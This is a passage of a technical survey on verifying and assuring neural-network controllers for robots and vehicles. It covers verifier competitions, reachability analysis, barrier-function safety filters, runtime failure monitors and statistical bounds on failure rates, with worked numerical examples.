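VNN-COMP is an annual competition for neural network verification tools, which the organisers run on hardware of equal cost. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams entered in 2025 and that the winner was α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with branch and bound. α,β-CROWN won again in 2026 against twelve other tools, settling 3,164 of the 3,373 problems (94%) in the main track.

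That percentage needs some unpacking. Nearly a third of the problems (1,080) concern text classifiers with only about 4,000 parameters, and without them the rate is 91%. "Settled" also includes finding a counterexample, which happened 1,182 times, so the number of proofs is 1,982. Here are the winner's results on some of the benchmarks:

| Benchmark | What the networks do | Parameters | Proven | Refuted | Unsettled |
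|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSNC-ReLU | Stabilise a simulated drone | 275 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | Advise aircraft how to turn | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| ViT | Classify small images | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| LinearizeNN | Steer a taxiing aircraft | 203,000 | 59 | 1 | 0 |
| Traffic signs | Recognise road signs | 0.9–1.7 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 | Classify small images | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
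| MetaRoom | Recognise indoor objects | 0.5–7.4 million | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| VGGNet-16 | Classify photographs | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Whether a problem can be solved depends on the network's architecture and the size of the input set, as well as the size of the network. The ViT networks are small transformers, yet the winner failed to solve 77 of their problems. Some of the VGGNet-16 problems let only a single pixel vary. In MetaRoom, the camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre, which is far less than a mobile robot would move in use.

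Splitting accounts for much of the success. A deliberately simple entry, SuperSimple, used CROWN and α-CROWN without any branching and proved 544 properties, against the winner's 1,982. (The comparison is a little unfair, because some benchmarks leave out problems that plain CROWN can solve.)

Engineers can also train a network to be easier to verify, but this lowers its accuracy. The competition included a set of image classifiers trained this way. Those trained to withstand changes of up to 2/255 in each pixel's brightness classified 84–85% of ordinary test images correctly. Those trained for changes of up to 8/255 classified only about 57% correctly, and for about 35% of images α,β-CROWN could prove that the answer was right and would stay right under any such change.

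Verifiers are programs and can have bugs. Ladner and colleagues recorded penalties for wrong or unsupported answers against eight of the thirteen tools, including 94 for NeuralSAT and one for the winner. Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, came second with none. Even a record without penalties is only test evidence that a verifier is correct. On the ViT benchmark, a tool called ACT reported all 200 properties as proven. It may have proven them all, but the benchmark's designers had removed nearly every problem with a known counterexample, so a program that always answered "safe" would have got the same score.

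Many verifiers treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but the computer that runs the network rounds numbers, so a proof may not hold for the network as it runs. The organisers hope eventually to require each claimed proof in a form that an independent program can check, which would at least remove the need to trust the verifier's code.

### From one decision to a whole crossing

A proof that the robot obeys its rule has to include how the robot moves as well as what the toy network commands. Even if the network provably never commands more than 0.9 metres per second, the robot may still be rolling at 1.8 when the pedestrian comes within half a metre.

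Suppose the robot is travelling at 2 metres per second when someone 4 metres ahead hurries towards it at the same speed. The robot takes 0.2 seconds to react and then brakes at 2 metres per second squared. By the time it has slowed to 1 metre per second, the gap has shrunk by 2.55 metres, to 1.45 metres. The gap would be larger for anyone who starts further away or walks more slowly, so this one calculation covers those cases too.

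Learned controllers rarely have such a convenient worst case, so reachability analysis starts with a set of possible states (position, speed, heading) and bounds the controller's commands over that set. It then uses the equations of motion to calculate a set that contains every state the machine could be in one step later, and repeats this until the end of the episode. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the machine stays safe for the whole episode from every state in the initial set.

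In plain interval analysis, the overestimate from each step carries over into the next. Suppose a robot is up to 10 centimetres off the centre of its path, and its controller halves the error at every step. After one step the error is at most 5 centimetres, but interval analysis gives a range from −15 to 15, because it combines the error (−10 to 10) and the correction (−5 to 5) as if they were unrelated. After five steps it allows an error of 76 centimetres, when the true maximum is about 3 millimetres, so it would reject a good controller.

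Better methods track how the correction depends on the error. If linear bounds show that the correction is half the error, give or take 0.2 centimetres, the calculated maximum error shrinks from 10 centimetres to 5.2, 2.8 and 1.6, and eventually settles at 0.4. But in a machine whose motion magnifies small errors, even that 0.2-centimetre uncertainty grows with every step. To preserve such relationships, tools use shapes such as CORA's zonotopes (roughly, boxes that can slant) and star sets, which *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) extends to video and other new kinds of input.

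These tools can still handle only small systems. ARCH-COMP, a competition for verifying control systems, has a category for neural controllers, whose 2025 suite contains 12 tasks on nine systems. In each task, the machine must reach a target and avoid unsafe states. *Closing the Loop* (2026) used the suite to test CLIPPER, a new branch-and-bound tool, which solved two tasks that CORA left unsolved. The two systems, an aeroplane with 12 state variables and an attitude controller with 6, were among the largest in the suite. The analyses were also in discrete time, which means they checked the machine only at successive steps. A robot that moves at 2 metres per second and makes five decisions a second travels 40 centimetres between decisions.

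Some proofs need to check only a single step instead of a long chain of them. If no state in a safe set can lead out of the set in one step, a machine that starts inside it stays inside forever. Control barrier functions are based on this idea. The VNN-COMP benchmark Cersyve poses such problems for simulated systems with two to six state variables. The winning verifier settled all 12 problems, proving the property in six and refuting it in six.

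Cameras make verification harder because no equation gives the image that a robot will see from a given position. For the aircraft-taxiing networks in the table, the designers connected the controller to a generative model, a network that produces images. The verifier can then start from the aircraft's position and heading and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. The proof covers only the images that the generator can produce. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) lists correct and useful abstractions of the environment among the open problems for learned controllers, along with scalability and the limited range of properties that can be stated.

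### Steering through fog that nobody drove in

In *Testing Between the Test Cases*, Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) tried to verify a camera-based policy against weather instead of arbitrary pixel changes. They trained four networks to steer a car in the CARLA driving simulator, two on a highway and two on an urban arterial road with tighter bends. For each road, they trained one network only in clear conditions and the other also in fog, at night and in low sun. The highway networks have 5,152 and 15,456 ReLU neurons, and the arterial networks have 50,944 and 101,888. The networks control only the steering, the speed stays at 20 miles per hour, and the front camera is the only sensor.

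To describe fog mathematically, they rendered two images from exactly the same position, one clear and one foggy, and blended them:

$$x(s)=x_{\text{clear}}+s\,(x_{\text{fog}}-x_{\text{clear}}),\qquad 0\le s\le 1$$

The verifier thus handles one unknown, the strength s, instead of thousands of pixels. Ghalan and colleagues split the range of s into 16 pieces and applied plain CROWN to each. With only four pieces, one of the bounds exceeded the limit.

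The limit itself comes from the width of the lane. The lane is 3.5 metres wide and the car 2.164, so a centred car has 0.668 metres (2.19 feet) to spare on each side. If a small steering error Δδ lasts for T seconds at speed v, a car with wheelbase L drifts sideways by

$$y=\frac{v^2T^2}{2L}\,\Delta\delta$$

They set T to 1.85 seconds, which makes the largest tolerable error 1.2% of full steering lock, or about 0.8 degrees. At positions about 14 metres apart, they bounded how much the disturbance could change the network's steering from its clear-weather output. They then averaged these changes over the lap and called the network certified if the average stayed within the tolerance. The value of s could differ between positions.

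On the highway, the certification results matched the simulated drives in every case. The clear-trained network was certified in fog and kept its lane there, but at night and in low sun it was not certified and left its lane. The mixed-trained network was certified and kept its lane in every condition. On the arterial, the clear-trained network left its lane in fog, at night and in low sun, and was certified for none of them. The mixed-trained network kept its lane in all three but was certified only for low sun.

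The clear-trained arterial network's average steering error was 0.69 of the tolerance in full-strength fog and 0.37 in full-strength low sun, so a check at full strength alone would have passed it in both conditions. The error peaked at intermediate strengths, reaching 1.01 times the tolerance at 41% fog and 1.87 times at 60% low sun. The toy network's error was also larger in the middle of the range than at either end.

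Ghalan and colleagues' evidence doesn't quite show, as they conclude, that the failures had been between the test cases all along. The car left its lane on laps in full fog and full low sun, where their own calculation gave an error within the tolerance. So the criterion was wrong about conditions they drove in, and they haven't yet driven in the intermediate ones. The car may instead have drifted to positions from which the verifier had no images.

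The two refusals for the mixed-trained network are easier to explain. No constant strength of fog or darkness takes it out of tolerance, but the worst combination of strengths does, at 1.18 and 1.21 times the limit. In that combination, the strength changes from one position to the next so that all the errors act in the same direction, which never happens in the simulated weather.

The paper's figure of 10¹³³ combinations, from ten strengths at each of 133 positions on the arterial, makes the method look more useful than it is. Nobody could drive that many combinations, but a tester can find the worst one by trying ten images at each position, 1,330 in all, because the criterion is an average to which each position contributes separately. The proof's advantage is that it also covers the strengths between those ten.

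The value of T also matters a good deal. Ghalan and colleagues chose it to fit the steering error at which cars began to leave the lane on the highway, and reused it for the arterial. The highway verdicts hold across a wide range of values. On the arterial, shortening T by about a hundredth of a second would bring the fog result of 1.01 back within tolerance, but the low-sun result would stay outside tolerance until T fell to about 1.35 seconds.

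A certificate in this experiment also doesn't prove that the car stays in its lane, because it concerns the average error over a lap. A lap of the arterial takes about four minutes, so an error of five times the tolerance that lasts ten seconds on one bend adds less than a quarter of the tolerance to the average, yet is easily enough to take the car out of its lane. The experiment also took place entirely in a simulator, and an equal blend of a clear and a foggy image may not look like thin fog. Ghalan and colleagues first tried a physical formula for fog, but the network reacted to it far more strongly than to the simulator's own fog. They left out rain because CARLA renders it with a random element that a blend can't represent.

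### Certificates from added noise

All these methods require access to the network's weights, and they take more computation as the network grows. Randomized smoothing only requires running the network, so it suits much larger ones. The robot adds random noise to the camera image many times, runs the network on each noisy copy, and uses the most common answer in place of the original policy's output.

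The vote changes slowly as the image changes, because the noisy copies of two similar images overlap heavily. In 2019, Jeremy Cohen and colleagues proved how far an image can move before the winner can change. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and "brake" wins on at least a share p of all possible noisy copies, with p above one half, the vote remains "brake" for every image within a distance

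$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, and the distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all the pixels.

Nobody can try all possible noisy copies, so p has to be estimated from a sample. If all 1,000 sampled copies give "brake", then p is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence. With σ = 0.25 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, R is then about 0.62. For a grey image of 224 by 224 pixels, that allows a uniform change of 0.0028 per pixel, which is less than one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels and less than the change caused by a cloud passing over the sun.

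The 0.993 is a share of artificial noisy copies of one image, and the 99.9% is the confidence that the 1,000 copies were not misleading. Neither is a failure rate, because both would be the same whether the scene in the image occurs every day or never. The certificate applies to the vote, not to the original network, so the robot has to keep adding noise and voting in service. At 1,000 copies per decision and five decisions a second, it must run the network 5,000 times a second.

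Other statistical methods can substitute for a proof that would take too much computation. For example, the tool by Tumlin and colleagues has a probabilistic mode, based on conformal inference, for problems that its exact analysis can't handle.

### The verified region

The verified region Ω is the set of scenarios for which someone has proved that nothing unsafe can happen, so that

$$f(x)=0\quad\text{for every } x\in\Omega$$

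Most of the proofs in VNN-COMP don't supply an Ω by themselves, because a scenario is a complete episode. They show that an image classifier gives the same answer when a few pixels change, which doesn't establish whether a robot will hit anyone. A proof can support a statement about crossings only if it covers the whole control loop or a rule that must hold at every moment.

The braking calculation above gives a simple example, if the robot also keeps its speed down until the pedestrian has passed. Let Ω contain every crossing on which a single pedestrian comes into view at least 4 metres away and walks no faster than 2 metres per second, and the robot reacts within 0.2 seconds and brakes at 2 metres per second squared or more. The calculation proves that f = 0 on all of Ω, which no number of simulated crossings could do, and it requires no assumption about how common each crossing is.

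For the same reason, the proof can't supply the failure rate. If 99% of real crossings belong to Ω, the robot might still fail on all the others, so the proof alone only limits the failure rate to 1 in 100, which is a thousand times the threshold. The developer still needs evidence about what share of crossings belong to Ω and how often the robot fails on the rest. Testing can then concentrate on the crossings outside Ω.

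The proof also depends on the equations being right. On wet leaves the robot may brake at only 1 metre per second squared, and then the 4-metre gap closes before it has slowed to 1 metre per second. This does not invalidate the proof, because Ω never included such a crossing. But an operator who assumes that Ω includes every dry day will treat a crossing over wet leaves on a dry day as proven safe.

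Zheng and colleagues regard end-to-end verification of AI-controlled machines as computationally intractable and recommend proving the parts separately. For example, one proof might show that the planner is safe as long as the vision system locates every pedestrian to within 20 centimetres. This is much easier to prove, but somebody must then show that the vision system is that accurate, usually by testing. The uncertainty now lies in a single assumption, which is easier to examine than a network with millions of weights. A robot can also measure some of the assumed quantities while driving, such as the distance at which a pedestrian came into view.

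## Safety filters and monitors that act while the machine runs

A safety filter is a small program between the policy and the motors. It passes on the policy's command if the command is safe and changes it if it isn't. For example, a robot can use its measured distance to a pedestrian to correct an unsafe command. Engineers have to verify only the filter, which can be a single line of arithmetic, because the proof holds whatever command the policy outputs.

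### Stopping before the pedestrian

Many filters use a control barrier function. This is a formula h(z) that is zero or positive when the machine's state z (its position, speed and surroundings at one moment) is safe, and negative when it isn't. The filter allows only commands that satisfy

$$\dot h(z)\ \ge\ -k\,h(z),\qquad k>0$$

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes. So h may fall, but ever more slowly as it approaches zero. If it starts at h₀, then t seconds later it is still at least h₀e⁻ᵏᵗ, which is never negative. (The general definition allows other increasing functions of h in place of kh, provided they are zero when h is zero.)

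Suppose a pedestrian is standing d metres ahead of the delivery robot, which is moving at speed v and can brake at up to b. It needs v²/2b metres to stop and should keep half a metre to spare, so

$$h=d-0.5-\frac{v^2}{2b}$$

The distance shrinks at rate v, and the speed changes at the acceleration u that the policy proposes, so ḣ = −v − vu/b. Putting this into the inequality and solving for u gives the filter:

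$$u\ \le\ b\left(\frac{k\,h}{v}-1\right)$$

With b = 2, k = 1 and a speed of 2 metres per second, the limit on u is d − 3.5. At 4 metres from the pedestrian, the policy may accelerate the robot at up to 0.5 metres per second squared. At 3.5 metres it may not accelerate at all, at 2.5 metres the robot must brake at 1 metre per second squared, and at 1.5 metres it must brake as hard as it can. The filter never requires more braking than the robot can deliver, as long as h starts at zero or above. A larger k lets the robot get closer before it slows down; with k = 2, braking from the same speed starts at 2.5 metres.

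A pedestrian who walks towards the robot at 2 metres per second covers 2 metres in the second the robot needs to stop, so the robot must start braking fully at 3.5 metres rather than the 1.5 metres needed for a stationary one. If the filter can't tell which way people are walking, the robot must also brake hard behind someone who is walking away from it. He et al. regard this as a general weakness of such models, because narrow assumptions miss unusual cases and broad ones make the filter overly cautious again.

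### Backup controllers, shields and following distances

The Simplex architecture leaves the policy's commands unchanged until danger threatens, then switches to a simple, verified backup controller. For the delivery robot, the backup might be "brake fully in a straight line". The switch must happen while the backup can still prevent a collision. If the robot checks every 0.2 seconds and its top speed is 2 metres per second, it can travel 0.4 metres between checks, so it must switch at 1.9 metres from a stationary pedestrian instead of 1.5. Simplex intervenes later than the barrier function with k = 1, but the stop is abrupt. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends a Simplex layer for machines that use large pretrained models, with testing to help set the switching thresholds. Simplex suits machines that can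 safely abandon their task, such as a pavement robot that can stand still, but not a drone with a failing battery.

A shield blocks individual actions that could take the robot out of a set of safe situations. To find this set, engineers divide the possible situations into a finite number of cases and work out in advance from which of them the robot can stay safe whatever the pedestrian does. When the robot is two metres from a pedestrian, the shield might block "fast" and let the policy choose between "slow" and "stop". The number of cases grows exponentially with the number of variables used to describe the street, so shields need a coarse description. Kuutti (2021) put a similar set of readable rules, called safety cages, around a learned controller for a car's speed and also used the rules to guide the controller's training.

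Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shai Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at the company Mobileye proposed in 2017, is a set of such limits for road traffic. Its best-known rule gives the minimum distance to the car in front:

$$d_{\min}=\max\left(0,\ v_r\rho+\tfrac12 a\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2b_r}-\frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}\right)$$

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars. The formula assumes that the front car suddenly brakes at up to b_f, while the rear car accelerates at up to a during its response time ρ and then brakes at b_r or more. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it reacts, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance.

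If both cars travel at 30 metres per second, with ρ = 0.5 seconds and a = 2, b_r = 4 and b_f = 8 metres per second squared, the minimum distance is 79 metres, more than the 60 metres given by the two-second rule. If the front car is assumed to brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared, the distance drops to 23 metres. The formula is the same in both cases, so nearly all of the dispute about a safe distance is over the values of b_r and b_f.

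RSS also has rules for sideways distance, right of way and blocked views. Under its definitions, a car that follows all the rules is never to blame for a collision, though others can still hit it. If f counts every collision, the residual risk also includes those collisions, so proving that the car is never to blame does not bound that risk.

### What the guarantee rests on

The guarantee from any of these filters is conditional. Let A mean that every assumption holds throughout a crossing: the sensors locate every pedestrian, the brakes deliver 2 metres per second squared, and nobody approaches faster than 2 metres per second. The proof shows that no crossing is unsafe while A holds. It follows that

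$$P(\text{unsafe})\ \le\ P(A\text{ broken})\ \le\ P(\text{sensing})+P(\text{braking})+P(\text{people})$$

where the last three terms are the probabilities that each assumption breaks. The sum is valid even if the assumptions tend to break together, as they might in heavy rain. A developer could divide the threshold of 10 in a million into 5 for sensing, 1 for braking and 4 for people.

Every unsafe crossing involves a broken assumption, so broken assumptions are at least as common as unsafe crossings. Counting them on the same crossings therefore can't prove a lower failure rate than counting the unsafe crossings themselves. The benefit comes from testing the assumptions separately. A test rig can apply the brakes ten thousand times a week with no pedestrian near, and a camera on a lamp post can record how fast people walk with no robot in the street. This evidence also still applies after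 a software update, because the proof doesn't depend on the policy. Much of the work of proving the machine safe therefore doesn't have to be repeated every fortnight, provided that the filter and sensors stay the same and people don't react differently to the new version.

Safety filters help least with sensing, because finding pedestrians in camera images takes a learned model, and showing that it fails on fewer than 1 crossing in 200,000 is about as hard as the original task. Some designs get the information elsewhere. *Rural Intersection Safety for Autonomous and Connected Vehicles*, from CTS at the University of Minnesota, uses barrier functions to prevent collisions at junctions, but assumes that the car receives the paths of crossing vehicles by wireless. Designers can also learn the equations of motion from data. Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019) did this for a simulated pendulum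 and car in *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Continuous Control Tasks*, so their guarantee holds only with high probability.

If an assumption fails often, the bound is useless, however well the machine copes. If a jogger comes towards the robot on 1 crossing in 500, the proof shows only that the failure rate is at most 1 in 500, which is 200 times the threshold. Assuming that people may approach at 4 metres per second would cover most joggers, but the robot would then have to brake fully at 5.5 metres.

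A monitor that measures a robot's braking at every stop can make the robot drive more slowly on slippery ground. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) proposes linking such monitors to the written safety argument, so that a failed assumption triggers a review of every claim that depends on it. Its example is a robot that inspects a nuclear store. The robot slows down above one level of radiation and stops above a higher one, and in both states it ignores its operator's commands. The paper works out the design stage in detail but only proposes the runtime monitors.

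### Barrier functions in freeway traffic

Researchers at Vanderbilt University have tested whether the theory survives ordinary traffic. In their first test, Gunter, Nice and colleagues, in *Experimental testing of a control barrier function on an automated vehicle*, gave a Toyota RAV4 a cruise controller that held a set speed and took no account of the car ahead. On its own it would have driven into any slower vehicle. The barrier function was there to keep a gap of at least two seconds, so with s as the gap in metres, v as the car's speed and v_l as the speed of the car ahead,

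$$h=s-2v,\qquad u\ \le\ \frac{v_l-v}{2}+\frac{k}{2}\,(s-2v),\qquad k=0.1$$

If both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second with a 60-metre gap, the rear car may not accelerate. If another vehicle travelling at 25 metres per second cuts in 20 metres ahead, the rear car must brake at 4.5 metres per second squared.

They drove around Nashville for two months, with a trained driver ready to take over, and recorded 1.9 hours of driving under the filter's control. The recordings contain 106 stretches in which the car followed another. In 55 of these the gap was too short from the start, typically because someone had cut in, and the filter restored a safe gap every time. Once the gap was safe, it should in theory have stayed at two seconds or more, but it fell as low as 1.17 seconds and was up to 8.7 metres too short.

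The second test produced smaller errors. Gunter, Nice and colleagues (2025), in *Can control barrier functions keep automated vehicles safe in live freeway traffic?*, collected 1.17 hours of data in congested freeway traffic, again using a time-gap rule. When the car started with a safe gap, it later fell short by at most 3.4 metres, and 90% of the shortfalls were under 2 metres. When a merging car left it more than 5 metres short, it was returning to a safe gap over 98% of the time. It never came closer than 11.7 metres to the car ahead. Gunter and colleagues suspect that the car braked less than the filter commanded, an error their equations did not account for.

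The guarantee failed in both tests, but nobody crashed. The rule was much stricter than avoiding a collision requires, which left room for error. An engineer can use that room by setting the filter to two seconds and claiming only one. Outside the cut-ins, that claim would have held throughout the first test. But the largest error in two hours is a poor guide to the largest in a million hours. Cut-ins also broke the assumption about other drivers roughly 29 times an hour, so the rate of broken assumptions gives no useful bound on collisions in this traffic.

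Neither the filter nor the traffic made the test unusually easy, but the cruise controller was conventional. Gunter, Bunting and colleagues (2025) have since applied a barrier function to a learned controller in *Experimental Deployment of a Reinforcement Learning Automated Vehicle Controller*. *Experimental Validation of a Safe Controller Integration Scheme for Connected Automated Trucks* (2022) describes a similar trial of a truck with a safety filter. The truck's following gap never fell to zero on a test track, and the team then took the truck onto a public highway.

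A filter also protects only against what its formula describes. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, gave simulated cars faulty high-level orders, such as a route through a forbidden area. A Simplex filter that checked for collisions detected none of these faults in 108 runs, and the cars entered forbidden areas in 31% of the runs, the same rate as with no filter. A monitor that also predicted where the route would lead reduced this to 15%.

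### Alarms for unfamiliar scenes and likely failures

Nobody has a formula for whether a robot arm is about to drop a bottle. Developers therefore use monitors that learn what normal operation looks like. In the notation of *Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026), a monitor turns the history of observations and actions up to time t into a score s(τₜ), and raises an alarm at the first moment when the score exceeds a limit δ:

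$$T_\delta=\inf\{t : s(\tau_t)>\delta\}$$

The false-alarm rate is the share of successful runs that set off the alarm before the run's time limit. The missed-alarm rate is the share of failed runs that don't. Raising δ reduces false alarms and increases missed ones.

The simplest monitors measure how unfamiliar the scene is, but an unfamiliar scene isn't necessarily dangerous. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a robot that closes boxes succeeded in 91% of runs with boxes of familiar sizes and 41% with unfamiliar ones. A detector that used the policy's internal encoding of the scene caught every failure with the unfamiliar boxes, but it also flagged every success. With familiar boxes it caught only a quarter of the failures. The same work evaluates Sentinel, which checks whether the robot's successive plans agree and uses a vision-language model to judge the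 robot's progress. Sentinel caught all the failures, with false alarms in 13% of successful runs.

Recent monitors for vision-language-action policies do better on false alarms. Darwish, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *OGAM*, calculate which parts of the camera image most influence each action, and how much of that influence falls on the objects named in the instruction, on other objects and on the gripper. They compare this pattern with a recorded success, allowing for differences in speed, and stop the robot if it deviates for three seconds. They set the limit from successful runs alone, using a variant of conformal prediction. The tests were simulated kitchen tasks with reworded instructions and a limit of 20 seconds:

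| Policy | Failures caught | Successes stopped | Median time of stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 58 of 67 | 3 of 63 | 10.3 s |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 13 of 15 | 5 of 115 | 9.6 s |
| UniVLA | 24 of 25 | 3 of 105 | 11.5 s |
| π0.5 | 11 of 11 | 5 of 119 | 5.0 s |

The missed-alarm rate is between 0 and 13%. The monitor caught all 11 of π0.5's failures, but a sample that small only shows, at 95% confidence, that it catches more than 76% of them. Most of the misses were runs in which the policy attended to the right object but fumbled it. Other signals were less consistent. For example, the policy's own uncertainty revealed 91% of π0.5's failures but 15% of OpenVLA's.

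These figures make any monitor look better than it is, because every failed run lasted the full 20 seconds. A timer set to the time by which 95% of successful runs have finished would catch every failure and stop only 5% of successes. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, found the same problem in their own data, where a score that only counted elapsed steps separated failures from successes perfectly. A good monitor improves on a timer by warning earlier. *VLA-FAIL* (2026), which includes tests on real robots, suggests a trade-off between early warning and accuracy. One of its two signals gave early warnings, the other was more accurate, and only the combination was reliable across tasks.

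An early warning is useful only if something can still be done. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues saved the simulator's state every few steps and restarted it repeatedly from each saved point, 128,340 times in all. They studied 66 failures of OpenVLA-OFT. Only 14 had a saved point from which carrying on would probably have succeeded at least half the time. Adding a scripted recovery, in which the arm pauses, lets go if necessary and backs off before trying again, raised this to 34, though the same script made matters worse with a deliberately weakened policy. Without this recovery, the last promising point came at a median of step 44 out of 220, while a monitor that looked for lack of progress raised its alarm at step 133 on average.

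### When a needless stop does harm

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues also calculated whether acting on an alarm is worth it, if the only response is to stop and start the task again. With p as the share of attempts that fail, the highest false-alarm rate at which the monitor still pays is

$$f^*=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{\text{average saving per failed attempt}}{\text{average cost of a needless restart}}$$

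For OpenVLA-OFT, the failure rate p was 13.7%. The progress monitor saved the equivalent of 0.08 restarts per failed attempt by ending it early, and each false alarm wasted the equivalent of 1.24 restarts. The monitor would therefore break even at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The researchers had tuned it to a rate of 5%, but on new runs the rate was 7.25%. Another monitor, also tuned to 5%, reached 26.5%. With the two full-strength policies, none of the monitors they tried clearly did better than using no monitor, though one did in some tests of the weakened policy, which failed more often.

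All the failures in that experiment were timeouts, so the calculation counts lost time but not injuries. A monitor that prevents injuries is worth using even if it raises many more false alarms per failure, and it will raise many more because unsafe events are rare. Suppose the delivery robot is exactly at its threshold of 1 unsafe crossing in 100,000 and its monitor has a false-alarm rate of 4%. The robot then makes about 4,000 needless stops for every unsafe crossing. At 12 crossings an hour, it makes a needless stop about every two hours.

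Some of those stops will be in the middle of the road. Driving slowly can be dangerous too, and Nice, Gunter and colleagues, in *A Middle Way to Traffic Enlightenment*, designed a speed controller around the danger of an automated car moving far more slowly than the traffic around it. Let p now be the robot's failure rate per crossing without the monitor, r the share of failures that its alarms prevent, q its false-alarm rate and w the probability that a needless stop causes an accident. The failure rate with the monitor is then approximately

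$$p(1-r)+q\,w$$

If q = 4% and w = 1 in 1,000, a monitor that prevents 90% of failures only halves the failure rate of a robot that fails on 1 crossing in 10,000. The monitor cuts the original failures to 1 per 100,000 crossings, which is the threshold, but needless stops add 4 accidents per 100,000, for a total of 5. Checking the rule about speed near pedestrians won't detect these added accidents, because a stationary robot never breaks it.

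The value of r is also hard to establish. To show with 95% confidence that the alarms prevent more than 90% of failures, a test must include 29 would-be failures of the kinds that occur in use, and the alarms must prevent all of them. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, the robot would need about 290,000 crossings to encounter that many.

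## Bounding a failure rate by counting trials

Unlike proofs and safety filters, counting trials does not depend on knowing how the machine works. The robot crosses roads, a checker records every unsafe crossing, and a formula turns the record into an upper limit on the failure rate.

The formula is simplest when the record is clean. A robot whose true failure rate is exactly θ gets through one crossing safely with probability 1 − θ, and through n independent crossings with probability (1 − θ)ⁿ. A worse robot has a smaller chance. The developer therefore chooses n so that

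$$(1-\theta)^n=\alpha$$

where α is the accepted probability of passing a robot that is no better than the threshold. With α = 0.05, a clean record over n crossings supports the claim, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below θ.

For small θ the solution is n ≈ −ln(α)/θ, and −ln(0.05) is almost exactly 3. After n trials without a failure, the failure rate is therefore below about 3/n with 95% confidence, which statisticians call the rule of three. The delivery robot, with its threshold of 1 in 100,000, needs 299,572 crossings without an unsafe one. At 50 crossings a day per robot, this would take a single robot 16 years and a fleet of 200 a month. Raising the confidence to 99% increases the requirement only to about 461,000 crossings, but making the threshold ten times stricter increases it tenfold.

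The test often rejects robots that meet the threshold. A robot that fails half as often as the threshold allows has only a 22% chance of completing 300,000 crossings without a failure. To have a 90% chance of passing, a robot needs a failure rate 1/28 of the threshold.

### After a failure

One unsafe crossing ends the zero-failure test, but a developer who allows for failures in advance can still get a bound. Clopper and Pearson published the general method in 1934. If k of n crossings were unsafe, the upper limit is the failure rate p at which k or fewer would occur with probability α:

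$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}p^i(1-p)^{n-i}=\alpha$$

With k = 0 this is the zero-failure formula again. For the robot's threshold and 95% confidence it gives:

| Unsafe crossings allowed | Crossings needed | Chance of passing at half the threshold rate | Chance of passing at a tenth of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300,000 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 474,000 | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | 630,000 | 39% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,696,000 | 77% | over 99.9% |

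A longer test rejects fewer good robots without making a bad robot more likely to pass. The developer has to choose the row before testing starts.

### Fifteen billion crossings

Hoeffding's inequality, from 1963, is another common way to bound an average. For n independent quantities that each lie between 0 and 1, it states that

$$P(\text{true average}\ \ge\ \text{observed average}+t)\ \le\ e^{-2nt^2}$$

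If the robot has no unsafe crossings, the developer sets t to θ and needs n = −ln(α)/(2θ²), or about 15 billion crossings. This is 50,000 times as many as the exact Clopper–Pearson method requires for the same claim. The inequality has to hold even for quantities that vary as much as a coin toss, so it doesn't require fewer crossings when failures are rare. It is still useful when f measures severity on a scale from 0 to 1, because the Clopper–Pearson method only handles yes-or-no outcomes.

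*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes a certification scheme based on Hoeffding's inequality. A public authority sets an acceptable failure probability and a range of disturbances, such as glare or scratches on the lens. The developer then takes images that the network classifies correctly, disturbs each one at random many times, and estimates how often the answer changes. The inequality turns the average over the images into an upper bound on the failure probability. The paper's example is the camera of an automatic braking system, with a failure limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour at 99% confidence.

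Levy and Perl point out that a developer can calculate the sample size in advance, but they don't calculate it themselves. Their bound requires about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images, which would take 73,000 years to test at a million images a second. The zero-failure formula requires 4.6 billion images, which would take 77 minutes at the same rate. A sharper inequality in Hoeffding's own paper also gives 4.6 billion if every score is zero. Levy and Perl concede that their bound is very conservative and that certifying a real system is future work.

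Sample size is easier to fix than the method's other problems. The limit is per hour, but the method estimates a probability per image, and a camera that takes ten images a second takes 36,000 in an hour. The method also starts from correctly classified images, so it leaves out every pedestrian whom the network misses without any disturbance. And it estimates the rate for each image by fitting a normal curve instead of counting failures. In one comparison with exact results, on a language model, the fitted estimate was off by 0.17 percentage points. That error is small for most purposes, but it is over a million times larger than 10⁻⁹. The scheme sensibly separates choosing an acceptable failure rate from measuring the actual rate, but it can't yet support a claim of 10⁻⁹.

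### Failures per kilometre

Car makers usually count failures per kilometre instead of per episode. If failures occur independently and at a constant average rate A, the number over a distance τ follows a Poisson distribution with mean Aτ. The chance of none is e^(−Aτ), so a clean test has to cover

$$\tau=\frac{-\ln\alpha}{A}$$

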